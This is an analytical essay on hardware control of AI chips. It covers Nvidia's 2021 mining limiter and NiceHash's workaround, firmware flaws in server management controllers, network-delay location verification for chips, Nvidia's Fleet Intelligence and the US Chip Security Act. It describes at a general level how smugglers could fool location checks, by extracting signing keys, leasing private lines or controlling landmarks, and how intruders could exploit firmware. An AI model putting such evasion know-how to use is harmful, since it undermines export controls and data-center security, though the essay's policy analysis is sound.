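In 2021 Nvidia slowed down one type of calculation on graphics cards that people owned. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards during a chip shortage. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect the algorithm for mining Ethereum, then a leading cryptocurrency, and cut its speed by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of Nvidia cards instead. Sophos, a security company, likened the limiter to a denial-of-service attack on the owner's software, though one that Nvidia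 had announced.

An Nvidia spokesman insisted that the limiter was more than a driver feature. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes his description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware. The limiter held for less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver for developers that accidentally contained internal code removing the limiter in some configurations. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake because the driver had a genuine signature, which cards accepted, and no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew the download, but copies had already spread online. A few other checks still worked, including one that looked for the narrow motherboard connections common in mining machines.

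Nvidia then changed its new RTX 3060s, which from mid-May required a more recent driver, according to Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown tiny fuses in the new chips so that they couldn't run older firmware, which ruled out the older driver. Cards already sold could still use the leaked driver. The new cards had the same name and no special label, so buyers couldn't tell them from the old ones. Later that month Nvidia began shipping other GeForce cards with reduced mining speeds, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021).

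In May 2022 the mining-software company NiceHash announced that its program could fully unlock some graphics cards with Nvidia's mining limiter, as The Block reported in *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Defeating the limiter took a full year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash recovered 90% of the mining speed on cards with the third version of the limiter. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which removed the limiter's purpose.

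The episode is decent evidence that Nvidia can slow a chosen calculation on a customer's chip and will do so for a commercial reason, but weaker evidence that it could do this to AI chips already in use. The RTX 3060 had the limiter from its first day on sale, and Smith told a reader who asked why miners didn't use an older driver that no unrestricted one had existed before the leak. The H100 has years of unrestricted drivers with valid signatures, and owners could keep using one of those unless their chips already refused old versions.

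A limiter for AI would also be harder to build, because Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm, whereas AI programs vary a lot and share much of their arithmetic with scientific computing. Nvidia could more easily slow every program, but owners would notice at once. The people who defeated the mining limiter stood to gain perhaps five dollars a day per card, by Smith's estimate of the profit at the time. The owner of a crippled AI data center would have far more at stake and could hire better engineers, although data-center chips may be better protected than gaming cards.

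Nvidia says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* accepts optional software under the user's control but rejects controls wired into the chip. The vGPU licences fit the acceptable category reasonably well. The mining limiter fits it badly, because owners could not opt out and, by Nvidia's own account, the limiter relied partly on the chip itself. Still, Nvidia had announced the limiter, and it gave nobody a way to command the card remotely. Even if Nvidia's denial is entirely true, the company can still restrict a product through the software it signs.

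### How outsiders could gain the maker's power

Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware signing key could write firmware that would pass the chips' signature checks. The thief would still have to get it installed, either by breaking into the servers or by slipping a false update into a channel that operators trust. Attestation might then detect the false version, because its fingerprint would be missing from Nvidia's reference files, unless the thief could forge those as well.

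In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, then stole and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to disguise malware. The certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware, so the theft didn't give anyone control of AI chips. The group's demands included the removal of Nvidia's mining limiter.

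Flaws in firmware can give an intruder similar power without any key. One of the most serious recent flaws was in MegaRAC, management-controller software that the company AMI supplies to many server brands. It let attackers bypass the login and received the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management-controller flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium, a firmware security company with an interest in publicising such problems. A management controller works outside the server's operating system, so antivirus programs can't detect what an intruder does there. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious firmware planted in a rented cloud server could remain there when the server passed to the next customer.

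AMI's software is another shared dependency, because two data centers with GPUs from rival designers could both have it in their servers.

Nvidia's larger systems have an additional controller for the GPU board, and it has had flaws of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (September 2025), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one in systems with Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 chips. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could use it to gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller, and then possibly run code, tamper with data or disable the system. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported that Nvidia had fixed a flaw of the same type in the previous generation. An attacker who got into the BMC through a flaw like AMI's might therefore have been able to reach the GPUs.

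Gu and colleagues found a subtler weakness in confidential mode. The driver encrypts its commands to the GSP, but much of the accompanying bookkeeping data can still be read and changed. Someone who controls the server could use this to track the commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

Most of these attacks require the attacker to already have considerable access, and careful operators keep management controllers on a separate network. But an owner who refuses Nvidia's updates out of distrust leaves known flaws unpatched for others to exploit.

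### Who holds which lever

The table covers means of control that exist now or that a thief or intruder could gain. "Owner" here means whoever operates the machine, which for a rented GPU is the cloud company. The last column assumes the aim is to slow or stop the chip, not to alter its results.

| Lever | Who holds it | Needs a network connection? | Needs the owner's cooperation? | Would the owner notice? |
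|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding new drivers and firmware | Nvidia | No | No | Yes, but the effects build up slowly |
| Adding a restriction to a signed update | Nvidia | No, since a disk can carry the update | Yes, the owner has to install it | Yes, once the chip slows down |
| Revoking a chip's certificate | Nvidia | Yes, or newly copied revocation data | Yes, it has no effect unless someone runs the check | Only when someone runs the check |
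| Refusing access to attestation services | Nvidia | It affects only those who use the online service or need new data | No | Yes, at the next failed check |
| Letting a vGPU licence lapse | Nvidia, or the owner if the licence server is local | No, a lost connection also leads to a slowdown | Yes, the owner has to use vGPU software | Yes, performance falls to an idle level |
| Switching servers off through the BMC | The owner's administrators, or an intruder | Yes, usually to the management network | No, if an intruder gets in | Yes, at once |
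| Installing firmware signed with a stolen key | The thief | Usually, to deliver it | No, but the thief must deceive the owner or break in | Yes, though probably not who caused it |
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | An intruder with enough access | Usually | No | Yes if machines stop, perhaps not before then |

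## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and checking a chip's location by network delay

Nvidia doesn't automatically know where its chips are. An owner could drive a server across a border and run models on it, and Nvidia would probably learn of it only from an inspector, an informant or a journalist. Nvidia now offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors a customer's chips and helps the customer prove where they are. It was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use it. The software can't stop a chip from running, but it sends information to Nvidia, which decides who gets its next chips.

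### Turning delay into distance

The obvious ways of locating a computer are easy to fool. GPS signals barely reach the inside of a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. A VPN can disguise an internet address. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, therefore recommended timing how long a chip takes to answer a message:

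1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key that its maker put inside it, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which identifies the chip that answered.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

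A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ in kilometres can be at most

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

Brass and Aarne state the same rule using the one-way time. Timing the round trip is simpler because only the landmark needs an accurate clock. The number has to be random because an owner who could predict it could send the answer early and make the chip look closer than it is.

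Suppose the landmark is in Singapore.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | What the landmark can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip isn't in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but could be in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | The chip isn't in mainland China, which is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point, but could be anywhere in Singapore or peninsular Malaysia |
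| 25 ms | 2,500 km | The chip could be in southern China |

A reply in 15 ms would be enough for an official who only wants to know that the chip isn't in China, but not for one who approved a sale to Singapore and suspects that the buyer moved the chips to Malaysia.

Brass and Aarne worked through a similar case with real network measurements. The one-way delay between a landmark in Osaka and a computer in Tokyo was 4.665 ms, which puts the computer within 933 km of Osaka and makes China implausible. For a computer in Shanghai, the delay was 24.24 ms, which allows 4,848 km and rules out very little. Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, so even on a good connection the limit was more than twice the true distance, because cables take detours and every router adds a little time.

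A bad connection can make the limit useless. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one isn't evidence of smuggling, because an honest owner may just have a poor network.

### Why a smuggler can add delay but not remove it

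A smuggler could run a chip in Shanghai and use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it. The computer would receive the landmark's random number almost at once but couldn't sign it. It would have to forward the number to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and wait at least 38 ms for the signature. This wouldn't help the smuggler, because the delay would be too long to rule out China.

Delaying a reply is easy, and in some systems it helps an attacker fake a location. In a 2010 study that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers who added delays shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. These attacks work on systems that estimate a position from several delays at once. A system that checks only whether the chip is close enough to a landmark doesn't have this weakness, because extra delay only widens the circle around the landmark in which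 the chip could be.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to light in glass fibre, but radio and laser signals travel faster through air. Against a very determined opponent, Brass and Aarne suggest using the speed of light in a vacuum, since no signal can travel faster. This raises the limit to 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. In the Singapore example, 15 ms would allow 2,250 km, just enough to reach the southern edge of mainland China. Brass and Aarne expect this stricter rule might reject chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time.

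Assuming ordinary internet speeds instead gives smaller circles, but lets someone beat the check by leasing a private fibre line. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is little next to the cost of a large data center. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance among the method's technical difficulties, and the possibility of using private lines is one reason it is difficult.

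Each millisecond that the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to its estimated distance. If the landmark subtracts an allowance for signing, an attacker who can make the chip sign faster than expected can make it appear closer than it is. Attackers can also exploit the landmarks themselves. Brass and Aarne cite work in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

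Checking location by network delay assumes that only the chip can produce its signature. If a smuggler extracts the secret key, a laptop in Singapore can answer every challenge within a millisecond while the chip runs in Shanghai, and the landmark can't detect the substitution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes protecting this key as the main security problem for location checks on chips. Each Nvidia chip has its own key, so a smuggler would normally have to repeat the extraction for every chip, but smugglers have physical access to the chips and can take as long as they like.

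Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a GPU by tiny peculiarities in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but these are weak evidence of how well it would work on fleets of hundreds of thousands.

### Tests on real networks

Researchers have located ordinary computers by measuring network delay for years. An unsigned design outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, summarises two such tests. Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved about the same accuracy in the United States using 450 landmarks.

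*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the idea on rented AI chips, using a worldwide network of volunteers' measuring devices as landmarks. It placed a machine with an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of the data center the provider named. The nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the machine could be no more than 79 km from it. For a machine with an older V100, which had no landmark so close, the error was up to 270 km. The researchers also tried 11 false locations for both machines, and the measurements ruled out all of them. They discarded one of the 169 landmarks that responded in the B200 test because its reading was physically impossible, apparently because its registered location was wrong.

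These results are encouraging for honest operators but are weaker evidence about smugglers, because the landmarks timed a reply from the server's network port, not a signature made by the GPU. The researchers identified the GPU separately, from the timing of its internal circuits, and didn't test whether this could distinguish two chips of the same model, which a location check would have to do. According to Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, others have demonstrated the full method with H100 chips, which can sign their replies.

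Estimates of accuracy in practice vary. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, estimates about 50 miles (80 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The two figures are compatible, since accuracy depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is. Either would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring data centers.

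Brass and Aarne think that several dozen landmarks would cover the world well enough to detect smuggling, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Two dozen of Nvidia's B300 chips cost roughly $1 million.

Inspectors are more expensive, and a smuggler can deceive them too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, while one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Such replicas would fail a delay check because they can't sign a random number. Avellar and Grunewald rate both delay checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, and delay checks as much less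 intrusive. They note that a delay check reveals little while chips are switched off in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using delay checks as a first filter and sending inspectors where something looks wrong.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built an optional feature for verifying a chip's location and had been demonstrating it privately. The feature used the chips' confidential-computing functions, which include attestation. It inferred a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

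Nvidia described the software publicly the same month, mainly as a tool for keeping data centers running well. The company called it opt-in and said customers would install it themselves. It added that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", much as it had said earlier that year. In May 2026, Nvidia released the finished service for free.

The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects:

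- power use, temperature and how busy each chip is;
- memory errors, other faults and the condition of the links between chips;
- the versions and settings of drivers and firmware.

It sends these data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also verifies the firmware of supported GPUs by attestation, using Nvidia's server.

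The source code for the agent's package, *fleet intelligence agent*, is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. Operators can also save a sample of the agent's output to their own disk to see what it would send. They can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way, so they have to trust Nvidia about what happens to the data after it is sent. Nvidia says it will gather anonymous data on faults from all its customers to predict failures.

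Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it doesn't change the machine's settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled GPUs even if it discovered them through the service. A later version of the agent could in principle do more, but operators could compare its code with the old version before installing it.

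It is less clear how the released software establishes location. In its May announcement, Nvidia doesn't mention measuring delay. It says only that customers can view their machines by "compute zones", groups of machines they have enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If Nvidia relies on those labels alone, the dashboard only records where customers say their machines are. Measuring delay as well, as the 2025 reports suggest it does, would give Nvidia stronger evidence of where they are.

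Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Without attestation, the server would have no cryptographic proof of which chip had answered, so a location check on any of the roughly 4 million Hopper chips outside China would be weak.

### Compulsory for foreign neoclouds

According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive a week before the November announcement, 11 days after reportedly forcing him to resign. Congress was investigating how restricted chips had reached China, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives.

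Nvidia said it would require neoclouds from outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery, and created the post of chief compliance officer. A new vice-president for global intelligence will lead a national security team that deals with the US intelligence community, among others. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* linked the decision to new US rules on renting out chips remotely, which had taken effect on 19 November.

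Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date or list of chips and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also didn't say whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also committed Nvidia to sharing information with the US government. Under questioning, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had earlier claimed that there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security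 Act*.

In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access. Location checks could help against smuggling and intermediaries who pass chips on, but not against remote access, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that is at its declared location.

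Nvidia's engineers seem to have few doubts that the checks are possible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports a bill to make them compulsory, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's tracking measures. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". An industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called the same measures "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't answer a request for comment, so the account relies on what Foster says. It is consistent with Nvidia's demonstration of such a feature in 2025.

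### About one chip in a hundred

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips the company had shipped by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the total shipped to date.

The share of computing power could be a little higher, because many of the covered chips may be recent models. If all 100,000 were B300s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. That would be about 2% of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and probably under 1% now that the total has more than doubled. It is also somewhat unclear what Nvidia counts as a GPU. A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each as a separate GPU. If it did so here, 100,000 GPUs could be as few as 50,000 chips.

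Either way, the coverage is small. Nvidia's own cloud business runs "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Such estimates are very uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported one that ranged from tens of thousands to a million.

The customers who chose to install the software were also probably not the ones smuggling chips. Making installation compulsory should help, but a smuggler is unlikely to keep the software running after the chips arrive in China. Investigators would have to look for chips that never appeared on the dashboard or suddenly disappeared from it. To do that, they would need a record of who bought each chip, which is why Brass and Aarne recommend a central registry.

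Even if all foreign neoclouds complied fully, most chips would remain outside the scheme. Only about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, and some of that belongs to American cloud companies, governments and universities.

### Pressure through the next order

Nvidia can get a customer to cooperate without a kill switch if the customer wants more chips. Richard Rudometkin, whose company International Computer Concepts sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval for GPUs they didn't yet have, "by all means, we're going to do it".

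Losing access to future chips is a serious threat because the market is growing so fast. A neocloud that could buy no more chips would lose more than half its share of the world's AI computing power within a year, and its customers would probably leave for competitors with newer machines. Cutting off supply works slowly, so it would be of little use in a sudden seizure of power. It would also have little effect on an owner that already has all the chips it needs or can buy them from someone else.

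In Farrell and Newman's terms for banking and the internet, Nvidia already had a chokepoint, and Fleet Intelligence gives it some of the panopticon. The telemetry would show Nvidia how many chips an enrolled company runs, how hard they are working, and any location information. If a company suddenly ran all its chips at full power for weeks, Nvidia might reasonably guess that it was training a large model. This information would be useful to a government that wanted to pressure independent AI owners. There seems to be no public case of Nvidia cutting off a customer because of Fleet Intelligence data, but the requirement is only days old.

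Compulsory monitoring also discourages operators from running chips offline. A chip that is offline can't respond to a landmark server, and a neocloud that stops reporting may have its next order delayed or refused. Physical inspections could replace the network check at isolated sites, if Nvidia and BIS agreed to accept them.

### The case that checks would let more countries buy chips

Supporters of location checks argue that the checks would spread AI more widely. An official who fears that chips sold to Malaysia will end up in China, but can't check, can either restrict sales to the whole country or accept the smuggling. With reliable checks, the official could approve honest Malaysian buyers and investigate suspicious ones. Brass and Aarne expected this to reduce the need for export bans on entire countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes much the same case, as does Tao Burga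 of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

The argument is a good one for anyone who wants Diffused AI. A country that can't buy chips has little AI of its own to protect from remote shutdown, and a location check is much less intrusive than a ban. The check alone also doesn't let anyone stop the chip, although Brass and Aarne note that regulators could later combine it with features that slow or lock chips in the wrong place.

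But it depends on governments relaxing their restrictions in return, and so far they have added the checks on top of the restrictions. The US rules of November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Nvidia announced its requirement less than two weeks after the rules took effect. Rudometkin said that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

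Governments could also get most of the benefit without giving Nvidia so much information. A location check needs only a signature and a time measurement, and it can show roughly where a chip is without revealing how busy it is or what faults it has. A neutral organisation, or several governments together, could run the landmarks. Nvidia would still have to provide the signing function and the certificates that identify each chip, but it would not need to see the results.

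## The Chip Security Act and the 2026 US remote-access rules

Nvidia's monitoring requirement is company policy, so Nvidia can drop it at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The bill is mostly about tracking, but its first version would also have ordered officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work and to make any suitable method compulsory. Later drafts dropped that study but did not forbid the government from demanding a kill switch. Commerce Department rules that took effect in November 2026 give the US government power over foreign data centers that doesn't depend on any feature in the chip.

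### What exporters would have to do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. Under that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce would have had 180 days to require location verification for every advanced AI chip before export. A July 2025 draft of the House's *Chip Security Act* added a list of acceptable methods, which has changed little since:

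- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips, provided it keeps continuous control of them;
- network checks, in which a trusted landmark server times the chip's reply;
- other methods that the Secretary considers reliable enough.

Only the network check needs software or firmware. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could also satisfy the law, so the bill might become law without any change to the chips.

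The table compares four versions. The August 2025 column comes from a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, and compares it with the original. The last column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

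| | May 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
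| Reports to the government | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | A rule must require a report when a check can't rule out diversion | A rule may require such reports |
| Deadline for studying stronger methods | One year | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| Making stronger methods compulsory | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce must, if it identifies any | Commerce may | Commerce may |

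The location test in the 2026 versions is easier to carry out than the one in the 2025 versions. In the June amendment, destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Secretary adds. A chip approved for Singapore that turned up in Malaysia would not normally count as being in one. A network check with an error of several hundred kilometres would often be accurate enough, and it would reveal less about honest owners than a more precise check.

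The reporting duty became stricter in March and then weaker in June. Under the 2025 drafts, an exporter that never looked for its chips would have had nothing to report. The committee's text required exporters to report a failed check in itself, which would matter a great deal for chips that stop responding. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to have such a rule.

Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak and too slow. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require basic checks and until about December 2030 to require stronger ones, though it could act much sooner. Rehman also objects that the bill doesn't require periodic inspections to be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are, so an owner would have time to move incriminating equipment. The Super Micro case supports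 this objection, since prosecutors allege that the defendants fooled inspectors with replica servers.

### Could Commerce demand a kill switch?

The May 2025 version went furthest. It would have required Commerce to study, within a year, "workload verification methods", which check what kind of calculation a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce judged any method appropriate, it would have had to require that method in exported chips within another two years. Modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it, locking it or shutting it down. Read literally, it could also mean altering the chip's results, though nothing in the bill suggests that the sponsors intended this. Commerce could therefore have made a kill switch compulsory about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress.

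The sponsors soon retreated from this. They added a clause about kill switches in the July 2025 draft and had dropped both studies by August. A different study, on how to stop people from disabling or tampering with chips, is required in every version. The kill-switch clause survives in the June 2026 amendment. Under it, nothing in the amendment may be read "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area.

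The clause means that Commerce doesn't have to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one. Other parts of the June House amendment come close to giving the department that power. The Secretary must examine any method he or she considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips, and may then require "enhanced" mechanisms in exports. The definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware and hardware, and the four listed methods are only examples, so it arguably includes a lock that activates after a chip is diverted.

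Nvidia could reply that the law is meant to detect diversion, and that Congress mentioned kill switches because it didn't want them. This is a reasonable reading, but the company might have trouble getting a court to consider it. The amendment adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules. Nvidia could probably still argue that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the law, but those claims are much harder to win.

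Commerce might not need the bill to require a kill switch. It can already attach conditions to an export licence, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that current law contains no presumption that Commerce will approve an application. If officials made a kill switch a condition for selling to a particular country, Nvidia would have to build one or lose the sale. There seems to be no public case of Commerce doing this for AI chips, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to resist.

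No version of the Chip Security Act requires chips to stop working if someone diverts them. The original ordered a study that could have led to such a requirement, and the later drafts leave the decision to the Commerce Department. Foreign owners would be reliably protected from compulsory kill switches only if Congress prohibited them, both under this bill and as licence conditions.

### Which chips, and whose

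US export law identifies controlled goods by classification numbers. The bill mainly covers 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The June amendment limits this coverage to products designed or marketed for data centers, which excludes gaming cards, and also exempts ordinary central processors and network switches. The bill could impose duties on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia and AMD, but it would not impose them on TSMC merely for manufacturing another company's design.

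No chip inside the United States would need a security mechanism, so the bill would apply to a minority of the world's machines.

The requirement partly covers chips already abroad, because it applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A Brazilian company that bought GPUs in 2024 and still uses them would not have to add anything, but it might if it sold them to another company in Brazil. But newly exported chips would soon outnumber these older ones.

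Commerce would get a separate power to gather information about chips exported earlier. It could verify the owner and location of any covered chip abroad and keep a record of each one's location and current user. The 2025 drafts let it demand the necessary information only from licence holders. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or overseeing exported chips, including those who provide physical security, which might cover a guard company at a data center in Jakarta.

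Rehman wants this register to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. That is a good reason to have one. But a complete register would also show the US government where its rivals' and allies' AI runs, and who runs it. An official who wanted to neutralise independent AI owners would find it very useful, even if the chips could not be controlled remotely. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, who would hold the register and decide which methods to require, at any time.

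The rules also favour some owners over others. A US-headquartered cloud company could meet the requirement by certifying that it still controls its chips. A foreign neocloud could do the same only if the Secretary judged it reliable, and would otherwise probably face audits or network checks. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, because American cloud companies have a lot to lose by breaking US law. But the independent foreign owners that Diffused AI depends on would face the closest monitoring.

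Commerce would have few staff for this work. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would oversee what is probably at least a million exported chips a year, so the department would have to rely heavily on information from Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies.

### Smuggling cases and the promise of easier exports

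Supporters argue that export controls don't work if nobody can tell where the chips went. The advocacy group FDD Action makes this case in its endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), and says repeated Chinese smuggling has helped Chinese companies develop AI. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that chips don't reach the Chinese military.

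Criminal cases made the argument for the bill more urgent. The committee approved it a week after prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

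The same article describes a case that the Justice Department announced on 25 March 2026, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, several times the price of a B300. The figures make more sense if the 600 items were servers with eight GPUs each, or about 4,800 chips. Even then, the case would account for only a few percent of the chips smuggled to China in 2024, which one estimate puts at 140,000. Such cases show that people try to smuggle chips in bulk, but they are weak evidence about the total because they leave out smugglers who weren't caught.

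They also support network checks, which dummy servers would fail, more strongly than they support the bill as a whole. Commerce could choose audits instead, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers for an audit.

Supporters also argue that better checks would let the United States sell more chips to trusted countries. This hope appears in the May 2025 bill, and the June 2026 amendment would require Commerce to recommend changes to export controls that give countries more flexibility if their chips have security mechanisms. But Commerce would not have to adopt any of its recommendations. The June amendment also omits the faster licensing that the August 2025 draft offered for chips with improved mechanisms, and mentions only unspecified "incentives".

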